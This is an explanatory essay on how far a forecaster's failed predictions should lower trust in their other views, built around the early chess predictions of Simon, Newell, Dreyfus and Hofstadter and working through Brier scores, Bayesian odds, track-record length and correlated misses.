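# How Much a Forecaster's Failed Predictions Should Change Trust in Their Other Views

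## The chess predictions and the question they raise

Several respected thinkers made predictions about chess-playing computers that turned out to be wrong. Critics took the errors as a reason to distrust the thinkers' other views, while admirers thought that being wrong about a board game mattered little. Probability theory and research on forecasting skill both bear on how much a failed prediction should lower trust in a person's other views. A *miss* is a prediction that turned out false or did not come true by its stated date. A *track record* is all of a person's checkable past predictions and their outcomes, including forgotten ones.

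Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize for economics in 1978. In a 1957 speech, published as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), listed chess among the activities in which digital computers would make no significant progress. Within two years, a chess program had beaten him. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be a general intelligence, with moods and other interests.

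Simon and Newell were too optimistic, Dreyfus was too skeptical, and Hofstadter was wrong about how machines would come to play chess well. A rule such as "discount the optimists" would have corrected for only the first of these errors.

### Chess programs from the 1950s to 1997

A chess program picks a move by looking ahead. It lists its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth, and then scores the position at the end of each line. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses what is best for itself, to find the first move that leads to the best result it can force. Programmers call this procedure minimax. No machine can run it to the end of the game, because the number of possible lines in a game of ordinary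 length has more than 130 digits.

A chess program can't examine every possible line of play. In 1950, in the first article on programming a computer to play chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to limit the search. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) explains that a program could examine all the moves but stop after a few turns, which Shannon regarded as brute force, or it could use rules of thumb to follow only the promising lines, much as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred the selective method and expected brute force to be slow and weak.

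The first working chess programs played poorly. In 1956 a Los Alamos group's program played on a six-by-six board well enough to beat a beginner. A year later, Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played on the full board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw followed in 1958 with a more elaborate program, which lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus emphasized that loss. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT researcher Seymour Papert (1968) objected that the program still had bugs. That is fair, but Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves rated the play of all three programs as mediocre.

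The first real advance came from Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, who began writing Mac Hack VI in November 1966. Two months later his colleagues entered the program in a weekend tournament at a Boston chess club, using a teletype connected by telephone to the computer across the river. It lost four games and drew one, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*. That spring it became the first program to beat a human in tournament play.

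Chess federations rate players numerically based on their results, and the average rating in the United States at the time was around 1500. The Chess.com writer billwall, in *MacHack Attack*, gives Mac Hack's rating as 1239 after its first tournament, 1493 at the end of 1967 and 1529 a year later. Other accounts give a single figure. Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, which it equates with a good high-school player, and Greenblatt remembered 1523. The figures probably differ mostly because they refer to different dates. By any of them, Mac Hack was at best an average tournament player in the year Simon had set for a computer to become world champion. It was still much stronger than earlier programs, including any Dreyfus had seen when he wrote.

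Mac Hack still searched selectively, following fifteen plausible moves at the first level and nine further down. In the 1970s, a team at Northwestern University whose program had won the first United States computer championship dropped selective search and had the program examine every move at each level. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes the team's description of this as "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The method's great advantage was that a brute-force program plays better on a faster machine without being taught more about chess. The Computer History Museum's *Middle Game* notes that computers at the time were doubling in speed about every two years.

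Better programming also helped. A technique called alpha–beta pruning let programs skip any line that could not affect the final choice. Iterative deepening had them search one level, then two, then three, instead of going straight to the deepest level. In an article for ChessBase, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer quotes a tournament organiser who recalled that iterative deepening alone took programs from strong amateur to nearly master level in a year or two.

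In 1988 the program Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Its builders moved to IBM and produced Deep Blue, which lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3½–2½ in May 1997. IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions per second; a leading program of 1962 had managed 1,100. Simon lived to see the match and discussed its lessons in a computing journal that August (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). Deep Blue owed its strength to the method Shannon had thought weaker. It had little in common with the human-like reasoner that Newell and Simon had set out to build in 1958, and it was built only to play chess.

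### The claim, the theory and the person

A failed prediction can count against the claim itself, the theory behind it, or the forecaster's reliability. People arguing about famous errors tend to switch between these without noticing.

No computer was world chess champion in November 1967, so Simon's claim that one would be was false, regardless of his talents or later prizes. The theory is the set of beliefs behind the claim. In Simon's case, it included the idea that human experts solve problems with rules of thumb, and that programmers could discover those rules and write them down. Someone can hold that theory and make a false prediction because they added a careless guess about how long the work would take. Reliability is how often a person's claims come true and whether their confidence matches their success.

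In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis separates Hofstadter's chess prediction from the theory behind it. Writing after the 1996 match, Davis called the prediction thoroughly disproved but argued that the match had shown Hofstadter to be right at a deeper level. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, and this ability to step back was the book's real subject. The distinction is sound, but Davis's use of it is less convincing, because he added that the deeper point would survive even if a later program overcame this human advantage, as one did the following year. Kasparov's win could lend the theory little support if a loss would not have counted against it.

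Papert, who had arranged the game that Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, imagined Dreyfus conceding a mistake about chess while maintaining that his general theory still held. Papert allowed that anyone may admit a mistake, but asked whether this one was due to Dreyfus personally or to the method he used. Dreyfus had inferred from the difficulties of early programs that they were close to a permanent limit. If that kind of inference had failed for chess, Papert saw no way of telling where else to trust it. His essay is a polemic that shows contempt for Dreyfus's competence in every chapter, but the question does not depend on its tone. A faulty method will have affected every other conclusion the person reached by it, whereas a mistake peculiar to one claim may not affect the others.

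More often, people go straight from a failed prediction to a judgment about the forecaster, or about a whole class of forecasters. In 2020, the economics blog Conversable Economist looked back at the 1957 speech and granted that past over-optimism does not prove present optimism unfounded, but said it does suggest that the most expert and imaginative people in a field tend to underestimate its difficulties. That may be true, but one speech is weak evidence for it, and Dreyfus and Hofstadter, who were also intelligent and well informed, erred by overstating the difficulties.

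### Why readers need track records

All of this matters more because readers often cannot check the arguments themselves. In the 1960s, Dreyfus argued that the number of possible lines grows too fast for any program to cope with, and that human players avoid the problem through a marginal awareness of the whole board, which no program has. Papert replied that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong, and that Dreyfus took the failure of one procedure for proof that none could work. Each man accused the other's side of not understanding the subject. To decide between them on the merits, a reader would have needed to know how chess programs search, and readers who needed an expert did not know this.

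Even that knowledge might not have been enough. Shannon understood the problem as well as anyone in 1950, and he had good reasons to expect little from brute force. Those reasons failed because hardware improved so fast and programmers refined a crude procedure so far, and nobody could have predicted either from his argument. A competent judge can therefore find an argument complete even when it depends on an assumption that only later events can test.

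Readers who can't program can still check a forecaster's past predictions, because they can see that a date has passed and count how many forecasts came true. The chess programmer David Levy (1997) did this for computer chess after Deep Blue's victory, reviewing two decades of predictions to establish who had been nearly right and by what margin. Such a count is a substitute for understanding the argument, and readers who can follow the argument should give it more weight than the count. But on most technical questions, most people are like the outsider in the 1960s and can't judge the argument themselves.

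### Terms for judging forecasts

Counting hits and misses is too crude if some of the claims were almost certain to come true and others were unlikely to. A *probability forecast* solves this by giving a probability for a claim definite enough to check, such as "a 70% chance of rain in Pittsburgh tomorrow". None of the three chess statements included a probability, which is one reason people still argue about how wrong they were.

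*Odds* express the same information as a ratio, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Odds are convenient because you can update them on new evidence by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose you play a stranger at a chess club where one player in five is a novice. The odds that the stranger is a novice are 1 to 4. The stranger then loses a queen within ten moves. If novices do that in 30% of their games and experienced players in 3%, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the odds become 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%. If both groups lost early queens equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

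*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster makes fifty claims at 80% confidence and forty come true, the match is exact. If only thirty come true, the forecaster is *overconfident*, meaning that their stated probabilities were more extreme than the outcomes justify. A single miss can't show overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get one in five of their 80% claims wrong.

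Calibration has a blind spot. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of this. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and square the difference; the score is the average of those squares, and lower is better:

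Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 in the long run. A colleague who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01. False certainty also worsens the score. If four out of five claims come true, someone who gave each claim 80% scores 0.16, someone who was certain of all five scores 0.20, and someone who said 50% each time scores 0.25.

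*Deference* is moving your belief toward someone's view because they hold it, apart from their arguments. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that an old footbridge is unsafe. A structural engineer who has inspected it says 70%, and you go to 60% without seeing her calculations. That step is deference. She then shows you a crack in one of the supports, and you go to 75%. The second step is not deference, because you would have taken it whoever had pointed out the crack. If you later learn that she badly misjudged another bridge last year, you have reason to take back part of the first step but not the second, because the crack is still evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

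## Establishing what was predicted and how it missed

Famous predictions tend to circulate as one-line quotations that are often stronger, weaker or vaguer than what the forecaster wrote. Before holding a miss against a forecaster, a judge has to find the original wording and work out which events would have made it false. The judge should also note what kind of claim it was, what conditions came with it and how confident the forecaster was. The judge needs these details to say how the prediction failed, since the event may have happened late, never happened, or happened in a way the forecaster did not expect.

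### Finding the original wording

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read many early AI forecasts in context. He found plenty of overoptimism between 1956 and 1973, but also that people commonly exaggerate some of the best-known examples. In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, a forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Nobody can now establish what Minsky told the reporter, but the quotation is too doubtful to count as one of his predictions.

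Context does not always show that a failed prediction was more modest than it sounds. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level intelligence, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep jobs that machines would do better, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon's prediction can therefore still be taken at face value, and it was false in 1980.

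The last of the 1957 predictions, as Conversable Economist reproduces it, was that most theories in psychology would take the form "of computer programs, or of qualitative statements". That version could hardly fail, since psychologists had always written theories as qualitative statements. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) quotes the full sentence, which is a bold claim because it ends "about the characteristics of computer programs".

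### Turning the wording into a checkable claim

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts a statement as a prediction if someone who believes it should expect different events from someone who does not. The paper sorts predictions about AI into four types, each of which fails in its own way.

A *timeline* prediction gives a date for a milestone, as Simon did for chess, and it misses if the date passes before the milestone is reached. A *scenario* prediction says what will happen if some condition is met, for example that mass unemployment will follow if human-level AI arrives and costs little to copy and operate. Nothing can refute that example until someone builds such an AI.

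A *plan* is a claim that a particular course of action will reach a particular goal, so it fails if people carry it out and don't reach the goal. Armstrong and colleagues classify the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, as a plan. The organisers wanted ten people to spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong because all these tasks turned out to be much harder than the organisers thought. That verdict seems too harsh, because the organisers wrote only that they expected a significant advance on one or more of the problems, and whether the summer produced one depends on what counts as significant.

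The last type, *issues and metastatements*, covers claims about a whole approach or field, including claims that something is impossible. Hofstadter's guess that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess is one example. It had no date, so it could not miss a deadline, but a single counterexample was enough to refute it. Dreyfus's 1965 paper is another example, although he later denied having claimed that anything was impossible.

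When a prediction is loosely worded, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version that events could refute. People are tempted to read an opponent's claim as absurdly strong and their own as too weak to be refuted. An honest reading often yields a weaker claim than the wording first suggested. For example, the researcher Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A machine could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the argument does not rule out advanced AI, although it sounds as if it does.

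They also ignore what forecasters later say they meant. People unconsciously come to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, so even a sincere clarification is poor evidence of the original claim.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon presented the predictions at a conference banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the ten years ended in November 1967. He based them on existing programs and on the speed of research. One program could find proofs of theorems in logic, another played a fair game of checkers, and a few could play rudimentary chess. He gave no probabilities, but he called his claims about these programs "very strong" and warned that there were still very few successful examples.

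| Prediction | November 1967 | December 2026 | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | False | True in substance since 1997 | Almost thirty years late, by another route |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | False | True | At least 29 years late |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear case | Depends on which critics count | Too vague to settle |
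| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | False | Doubtful, because of "most" | Late at best |

The chess prediction came with a condition about the rules, but that condition does not excuse the miss. A condition excuses a miss only if it is what prevented the event, and the rules were not what kept Mac Hack from the world championship. It was the best program in 1967, and it was at most an average tournament player. Those facts also count against a very literal reading on which the prediction has simply never come true, because Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was not for the official championship, as Sullivan points out, and no computer has ever held that title.

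Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, add that Simon foresaw the win but not the method. He had expected a program built on human experts' rules of thumb, but Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". Simon's prediction specified no method, so Deep Blue's method does not make it any more wrong, but the eventual win lends little support to his reasons for expecting one.

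For the theorem, the closest match Sullivan could think of in 1997 was a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory. It settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years. Sullivan objected that the program had not "discovered" the theorem, since a human had posed the question. That may be too strict, because elsewhere in the talk Simon used "discover" for finding proofs. A better objection is that few people outside the specialty would have called the result important. As of December 2026, that objection no longer applies, because computers now prove major theorems.

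The music prediction is the hardest to grade. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the results were aesthetically interesting. So he was predicting a change in critical opinion at least as much as a change in what computers could do. He did not specify how many critics had to agree, or how much value was "considerable". Sullivan had no example and asked the readers of his mailing list for one. Programs now write music in any style on request, but critics who disagree about its value can still defend opposite verdicts on the prediction.

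The new ideas spread slowly in psychology. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was as likely as any place to adopt them, and it owned a computer. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, but 56 of those went on debugging and maintenance, and by 1969 the centre had still run no simulations of thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein count Simon's prediction as unfulfilled. They also describe how psychologists came to see the mind as a kind of computer once personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon was right about the direction in which psychology would move, but he had predicted that most theories would be written as programs, and describing the mind in terms of computation falls well short of that.

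### Whether late is better than false

In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Someone judging Simon's prediction in 1984 could have said that it had missed its date, but not whether it was late or would never come true, since a prediction can be called late only after the event happens.

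A dated prediction combines two claims, one that something will happen and one about when, and it helps to grade them separately. Take two invented forecasters from 1957. The optimist gives an 80% chance that a computer will beat the world champion by 1967 and a 95% chance that one will do so by 2000. The skeptic gives 5% and 20%. The squared errors that go into their Brier scores are:

| | By 1967 (did not happen) | By 2000 (happened) | Average |
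|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 0.32 |
| Skeptic | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Their averages are identical, yet each would have badly misled some listeners. An investor in 1958 considering a company to sell championship-level chess machines should have believed the skeptic, because a machine that arrived thirty years late was no better for that investor than one that never arrived. A philosopher who wondered whether great chess requires something no machine can have would have done better to believe the optimist, since the delay didn't matter to that question.

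Many decisions fall between these two. Suppose an engineer tells a town to expect a severe flood within ten years, and the flood comes after forty. If the town built a wall that lasts a century, the warning was still worth having, although the town paid for the wall earlier than it needed to. If it bought ten years of flood insurance, the warning cost it money and did no good. So how much the delay matters depends on whether people's response to the warning was still useful when the event came.

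Some leniency about dates is still reasonable. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for the year 2009, they counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They also stressed that a prediction had to be useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not just impressive in hindsight. Two extra years on a ten-year forecast is a margin of 20%, whereas Simon's chess prediction would have needed almost 300%.

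### Simon's own verdict, and the defences of people who were wrong

Simon did not think the predictions had failed. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where he had published the one about chess (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon gave the reference and recommended reading the whole article. He said he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He also said that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons, adding in brackets that "some people never seem to learn".

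The email gives no argument for calling the predictions a success, but the likely arguments are familiar. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on world politics and went back to the experts once the outcomes were known. Many who had been wrong kept their theories and explained the miss away. Tetlock listed their defences, which included claims that only the timing was off, that the event almost happened, and that conditions had changed. Any of these can be true, so a judge has to check whether the defence holds.

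A forecaster may reply that only the timing was off. This is fair if the date was a minor part of the claim, or if the forecaster had described it as rough beforehand. Neither was true of Simon, who put the ten-year limit in the sentence introducing his predictions and repeated it in all four. The reply is an evasion if the forecaster offers no new date, because a prediction that may come true at any time can't fail. By 1998 Simon didn't need a new date for his chess prediction, because a computer had already beaten the world champion. As a list of things computers would eventually do, his predictions had held up better than many people in 1957 would have expected. But none of the four had clearly come true within ten years, so "highly successful" is defensible only if the dates don't count.

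Forecasters sometimes defend a failed prediction by saying that it almost came true. Someone who predicted that Quebec would vote for independence in 1995 was wrong by about one percentage point, and that should not be treated like a prediction that Texas would. The defence needs evidence from the time, such as a vote count, and not just a story about how things might have gone. The same reasoning should apply to successes that were nearly failures, but Tetlock's experts were readier to say that they had been almost right than to admit, after a success, that they had been almost wrong. The defence is not available for chess in 1967, because Mac Hack was nowhere near championship strength.

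The reply that conditions changed is strongest when the forecaster named the condition in advance, as Simon did with the rules of chess. It is also fair when something happened that no one could reasonably have allowed for. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon's later explanation for the slow progress in psychology, which was that psychologists did not know how to use computers and most campuses had no suitable machines. That is probably true, but it was just as true in 1957. Anyone predicting what most psychologists would be doing in ten years needed to take it into account, so it does not excuse the miss.

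Simon's remark that he would make the predictions again is close to another defence, that the forecast was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Armstrong and colleagues defend the Dartmouth organisers in much the same way. They consider the organisers' proposal the most reliable estimate anyone could have found in 1955, even though it turned out badly. This is a good reason not to call a forecaster foolish, but it does not make the forecast more accurate or show what the forecaster learned from the result. One of Simon's reasons was the speed at which research was progressing, and forty years later he had good evidence that he had overestimated it. If he meant only that anyone who knew what he knew in 1957 should have said the same, the remark is debatable but harmless. If he meant that he would reason about speed in the same way in 1998, he had ignored the most useful lesson of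 the miss. His email is too short and jocular to show which he meant.

### Levy's bet

The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the predictions in the journal that had printed them. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), he ironically advised forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." A single event can refute someone who says that a thing will never happen, while someone who says that it will happen can keep waiting for it unless they have set a deadline. Simon and Newell had set one. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), they took Bellman to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

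Ten years later, in 1968, David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet that no computer program would beat him within ten years. He was attending an AI workshop in Edinburgh at the invitation of Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department. Levy won a friendly game there against John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the Dartmouth organisers. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy challenged him to bet on it.

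Levy bet that no program would beat him in a tournament match within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The stake was £500, with McCarthy and Michie splitting their side. Levy recalls in Chess.com's *The history of computer chess part 5: Levy's bet* that he was earning £895 a year at the time.

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile until 1977. Then the Northwestern University program began to do well, and in August 1978 Levy played its latest version, Chess 4.7, in Toronto. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Programs started to beat some of the top human players only in the late 1980s, so McCarthy, like Simon, correctly predicted what computers would be able to do but expected it too soon.

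Levy's stake gives some evidence of how confident he was, which Simon's speech does not. An even-money bet has a positive expected return only for someone whose chance of winning is above 50%, so by accepting it Levy implied that he thought his chance was at least that high. Losing would have cost him more than half a year's pay, and few people would risk that on a chance only slightly better than a coin toss, though pride can make people bet too. A speaker at a banquet loses very little by being wrong, and the audience cannot tell whether "I am willing to make the following predictions" means 55% or 95% confidence.

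Two people who bet on a disagreement also have to agree on the terms before either knows the result. McCarthy and Levy had bet on a match, which Levy won 3½–1½ despite losing the fourth game to Chess 4.7. Without the bet, McCarthy could have cited that game as proof that a computer had beaten Levy within ten years, and Levy could have replied that one game in five proved nothing.

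## Calculating how much one miss tells you

Good forecasters also miss, so a miss counts against someone only to the extent that a bad forecaster would have been more likely to make it than a good one. We can calculate how much it counts with Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio.

### Updating on a single miss

Suppose a stranger tells you they are 90% sure of something. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every forecaster is either calibrated or overconfident, and that the overconfident ones' 90% claims come true only 60% of the time. You have no idea which kind the stranger is, so your odds are 1 to 1.

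The claim turns out to be false. An overconfident forecaster misses 40% of such claims and a calibrated one misses 10%, so the calculation is:

odds after = odds before × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1 × 4 = 4

The probability that the stranger is overconfident is now 80%.

Before the miss, you should have given the stranger's next 90% claim a 75% chance of coming true, halfway between 90% and 60%. Now you should give it 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. You can be fairly sure after the miss that the stranger is overconfident, but the chance that their next claim comes true has fallen by only nine percentage points, because even the overconfident forecaster is right 60% of the time.

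A hit moves the odds the other way, multiplying them by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. If the stranger's next three claims come true, the odds fall from 4 to about 1.2, and a fourth hit takes them to 0.8, so it takes about four hits to undo one miss. This is fair to the forecaster because hits are also more common. At the start there was a 75% chance of a hit, which would have raised the expected truth rate by three percentage points, and a 25% chance of a miss, which lowered it by nine, so the expected change was zero. A judge who counts only the misses will end up distrusting everyone, including perfectly calibrated people.

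The same miss matters less if you already had a firm opinion. If you had thought there was only a 10% chance that the stranger was overconfident, the miss would raise that to 31%, and the chance that their next claim is true would fall from 87% to 81%. If you had been 90% sure the stranger was overconfident, the chance that their next claim is true would fall only from 63% to 61%.

The answer also depends on how accurate you assume overconfident forecasters are. If they are right about 80% of their 90% claims instead of 60%, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2, and starting from even odds, the miss lowers the expected truth rate only from 85% to 83%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a failed prediction and still disagree about how much it should lower trust, because they assume different accuracy rates for overconfident forecasters.

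### How confident the forecaster was

To compare misses at different levels of confidence, you need a rule for how an overconfident forecaster behaves at each level. Assume that they claim four times the advantage over a coin toss that they really have. When they say 90%, which is 40 points above 50%, their true rate is 10 points above it, as in the example. Starting from even odds, a single miss then has these effects:

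| Stated confidence | Miss rate if calibrated | Miss rate if overconfident | Likelihood ratio | Probability of overconfidence after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 49% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 70% | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| 99% | 1% | 38% | 38 | 97% |

A calibrated forecaster gets nearly half of their 55% predictions wrong, so one such miss is almost no evidence against them. A miss at 99% is strong evidence of poor calibration, and it would take about eight correct predictions at the same confidence to offset it.

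The ratio of 38 assumes that you have the prediction and its outcome right, and the doubtful quotation from Minsky shows how easily a record can be wrong. If 5% of the results in your records are wrong, with hits entered as misses and misses as hits, a calibrated forecaster will appear to miss about 6% of their 99% claims, mostly because of your mistakes. The likelihood ratio then falls from 38 to less than 7. The original wording is therefore most worth checking when a miss looks especially damning.

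Many forecasters, like Simon in 1957, give no probability and just say that something "will" happen. If you think such a speaker is equally likely to mean 55%, 75% or 95%, you can average the miss rates over those three meanings. A calibrated speaker would miss 25% of the time and an overconfident one about 44%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75. That is much lower than the ratio of almost 8 for a miss at a stated 95%, because the miss is also some evidence that the speaker meant one of the lower probabilities.

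This rewards vagueness, because a forecaster who never gives numbers loses less trust with each miss than one who does, even though the one who gives numbers is more useful. One remedy is to count how often a forecaster's flat assertions come true, if there are enough of them, instead of asking whether the forecaster's confidence was justified.

### The length of the record

Suppose each person has some long-run hit rate that you don't know. If you begin by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, your best estimate after a number of hits and misses is:

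estimated hit rate = (hits + 1) / (hits + misses + 2)

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model because it uses a beta distribution for your uncertainty about the rate and a binomial distribution for the number of hits. The extra 1 and 2 amount to adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to everyone's record. Without them, you would conclude that someone whose only prediction was correct is always right.

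Compare two people who have each been right 80% of the time, one with 8 hits and 2 misses and the other with 80 hits and 20 misses. Each now misses once more:

| Record | Estimate before | Estimate after one more miss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 50.0% | 33.3% | −16.7 points |
| 8 hits, 2 misses | 75.0% | 69.2% | −5.8 points |
| 80 hits, 20 misses | 79.4% | 78.6% | −0.8 points |

The miss lowers the estimate for the shorter record more than seven times as much as for the longer one, because the shorter record leaves the true rate less certain. With 8 hits and 2 misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 94%, compared with about 71% to 87% for 80 hits and 20 misses.

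You can use a different starting point if you know how accurate similar forecasters are. If forecasters in a field are typically right about 70% of the time, you might start everyone with seven imaginary hits and three misses. The person with 8 real hits and 2 real misses still comes out at 75%, but one more miss now lowers the estimate only to 71.4%. The model assumes that the person's skill stays the same. It also treats all claims as equally hard, so it overestimates the skill of someone who mostly predicts easy things.

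Even a fairly long record can't settle fine distinctions. Suppose a forecaster claims an 80% hit rate and you suspect that it is really 70%. You want a test that wrongly rejects a true 80% only one time in twenty, and that detects a true 70% four times in five. The usual approximation for the number of forecasts you need is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

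The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve for the two error rates you chose. Telling two forecasters apart takes more forecasts, because both of their accuracy rates are uncertain. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, you need nearly 300 forecasts from each.

Gross overconfidence takes far fewer forecasts to detect. About a dozen are enough to tell a 90% hit rate from a 60% one by the same standard. A handful of predictions can therefore be enough to identify a badly overconfident forecaster, but not to rank two competent ones.

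### Predictions that fail together

These calculations treat each prediction as a separate test, but predictions often depend on the same event. Suppose an investor predicts that the shares of ten airlines will rise, but the price of fuel doubles and all ten fall. The investor has made one mistake about fuel, and counting it ten times would be a serious error. If the fuel price had fallen and all ten shares had risen, that should likewise count as only one success.

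A correlation, ρ, measures how closely the results go together. It is 0 if the result of one prediction tells you nothing about the others and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. If every pair out of n predictions has the same correlation, the average result is as uncertain as the average of this many independent predictions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of a sum. If the n predictions are independent, the variance of their total is n times that of a single result. Correlation adds ρ times the variance of a single result for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence.

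Simon's four predictions shared a deadline and an estimate of how quickly research would progress. If their correlation was 0.5, they count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent predictions. Four independent misses at 90% confidence would multiply the odds of overconfidence by 4⁴, or 256. As a rough shortcut, you can raise 4 to the power of 1.6 instead, which gives about 9. The 0.5 is a guess, because nobody can measure a correlation from four results, but any reasonable guess makes a large difference to the result.

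More predictions of the same kind can't make up for the correlation either. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand of them count as fewer than two independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, the 137 forecasts in the previous calculation count as about nine. Ten predictions on unrelated subjects are therefore better evidence of a forecaster's skill than a hundred about the same boom.

### Misses that everyone shared

Sometimes nearly every competent person makes the same mistake. Suppose ten commentators all give a candidate a 90% chance of winning an election, and she loses. Each has a squared error of 0.81, which is a very poor score for one question. But the miss gives you no reason to prefer any of the ten to the others.

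Relative scoring accounts for this by subtracting the group's average error on a question from each person's error on it. The ten commentators all score 0, so their ranking doesn't change. An eleventh commentator who had given the candidate a 70% chance has an error of 0.49, which is 0.32 lower than the other ten's, even though this commentator also expected her to win.

If all the commentators relied on the same polls, a careful one was about as likely to be wrong as a careless one, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The shared miss is still evidence about the group. If every doctor in a hospital overlooks the same disease, you have good reason to get a second opinion from outside the hospital, but no reason to switch from one of its doctors to another.

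A relative score helps you decide which forecasters to listen to, but the best of ten may still be poor, so an absolute score is more useful for deciding how much to believe them. Forecasters can also keep their relative scores from falling far below average by copying the consensus. A relative score near zero can therefore come from someone whose own judgment happened to agree with everyone else's, or from someone who used no judgment at all.

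"Everyone got it wrong" is a common excuse for a failed prediction, but it needs evidence from the time that others shared the mistake. Simon could not have used it for his predictions, because Bellman attacked them in print in 1958.

### Judging a source before the outcome is known

All of these methods need a known outcome. Often there isn't one yet, and people then use the claim to judge the source and the source to judge the claim. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a simple version of this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), where a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and you don't know which.

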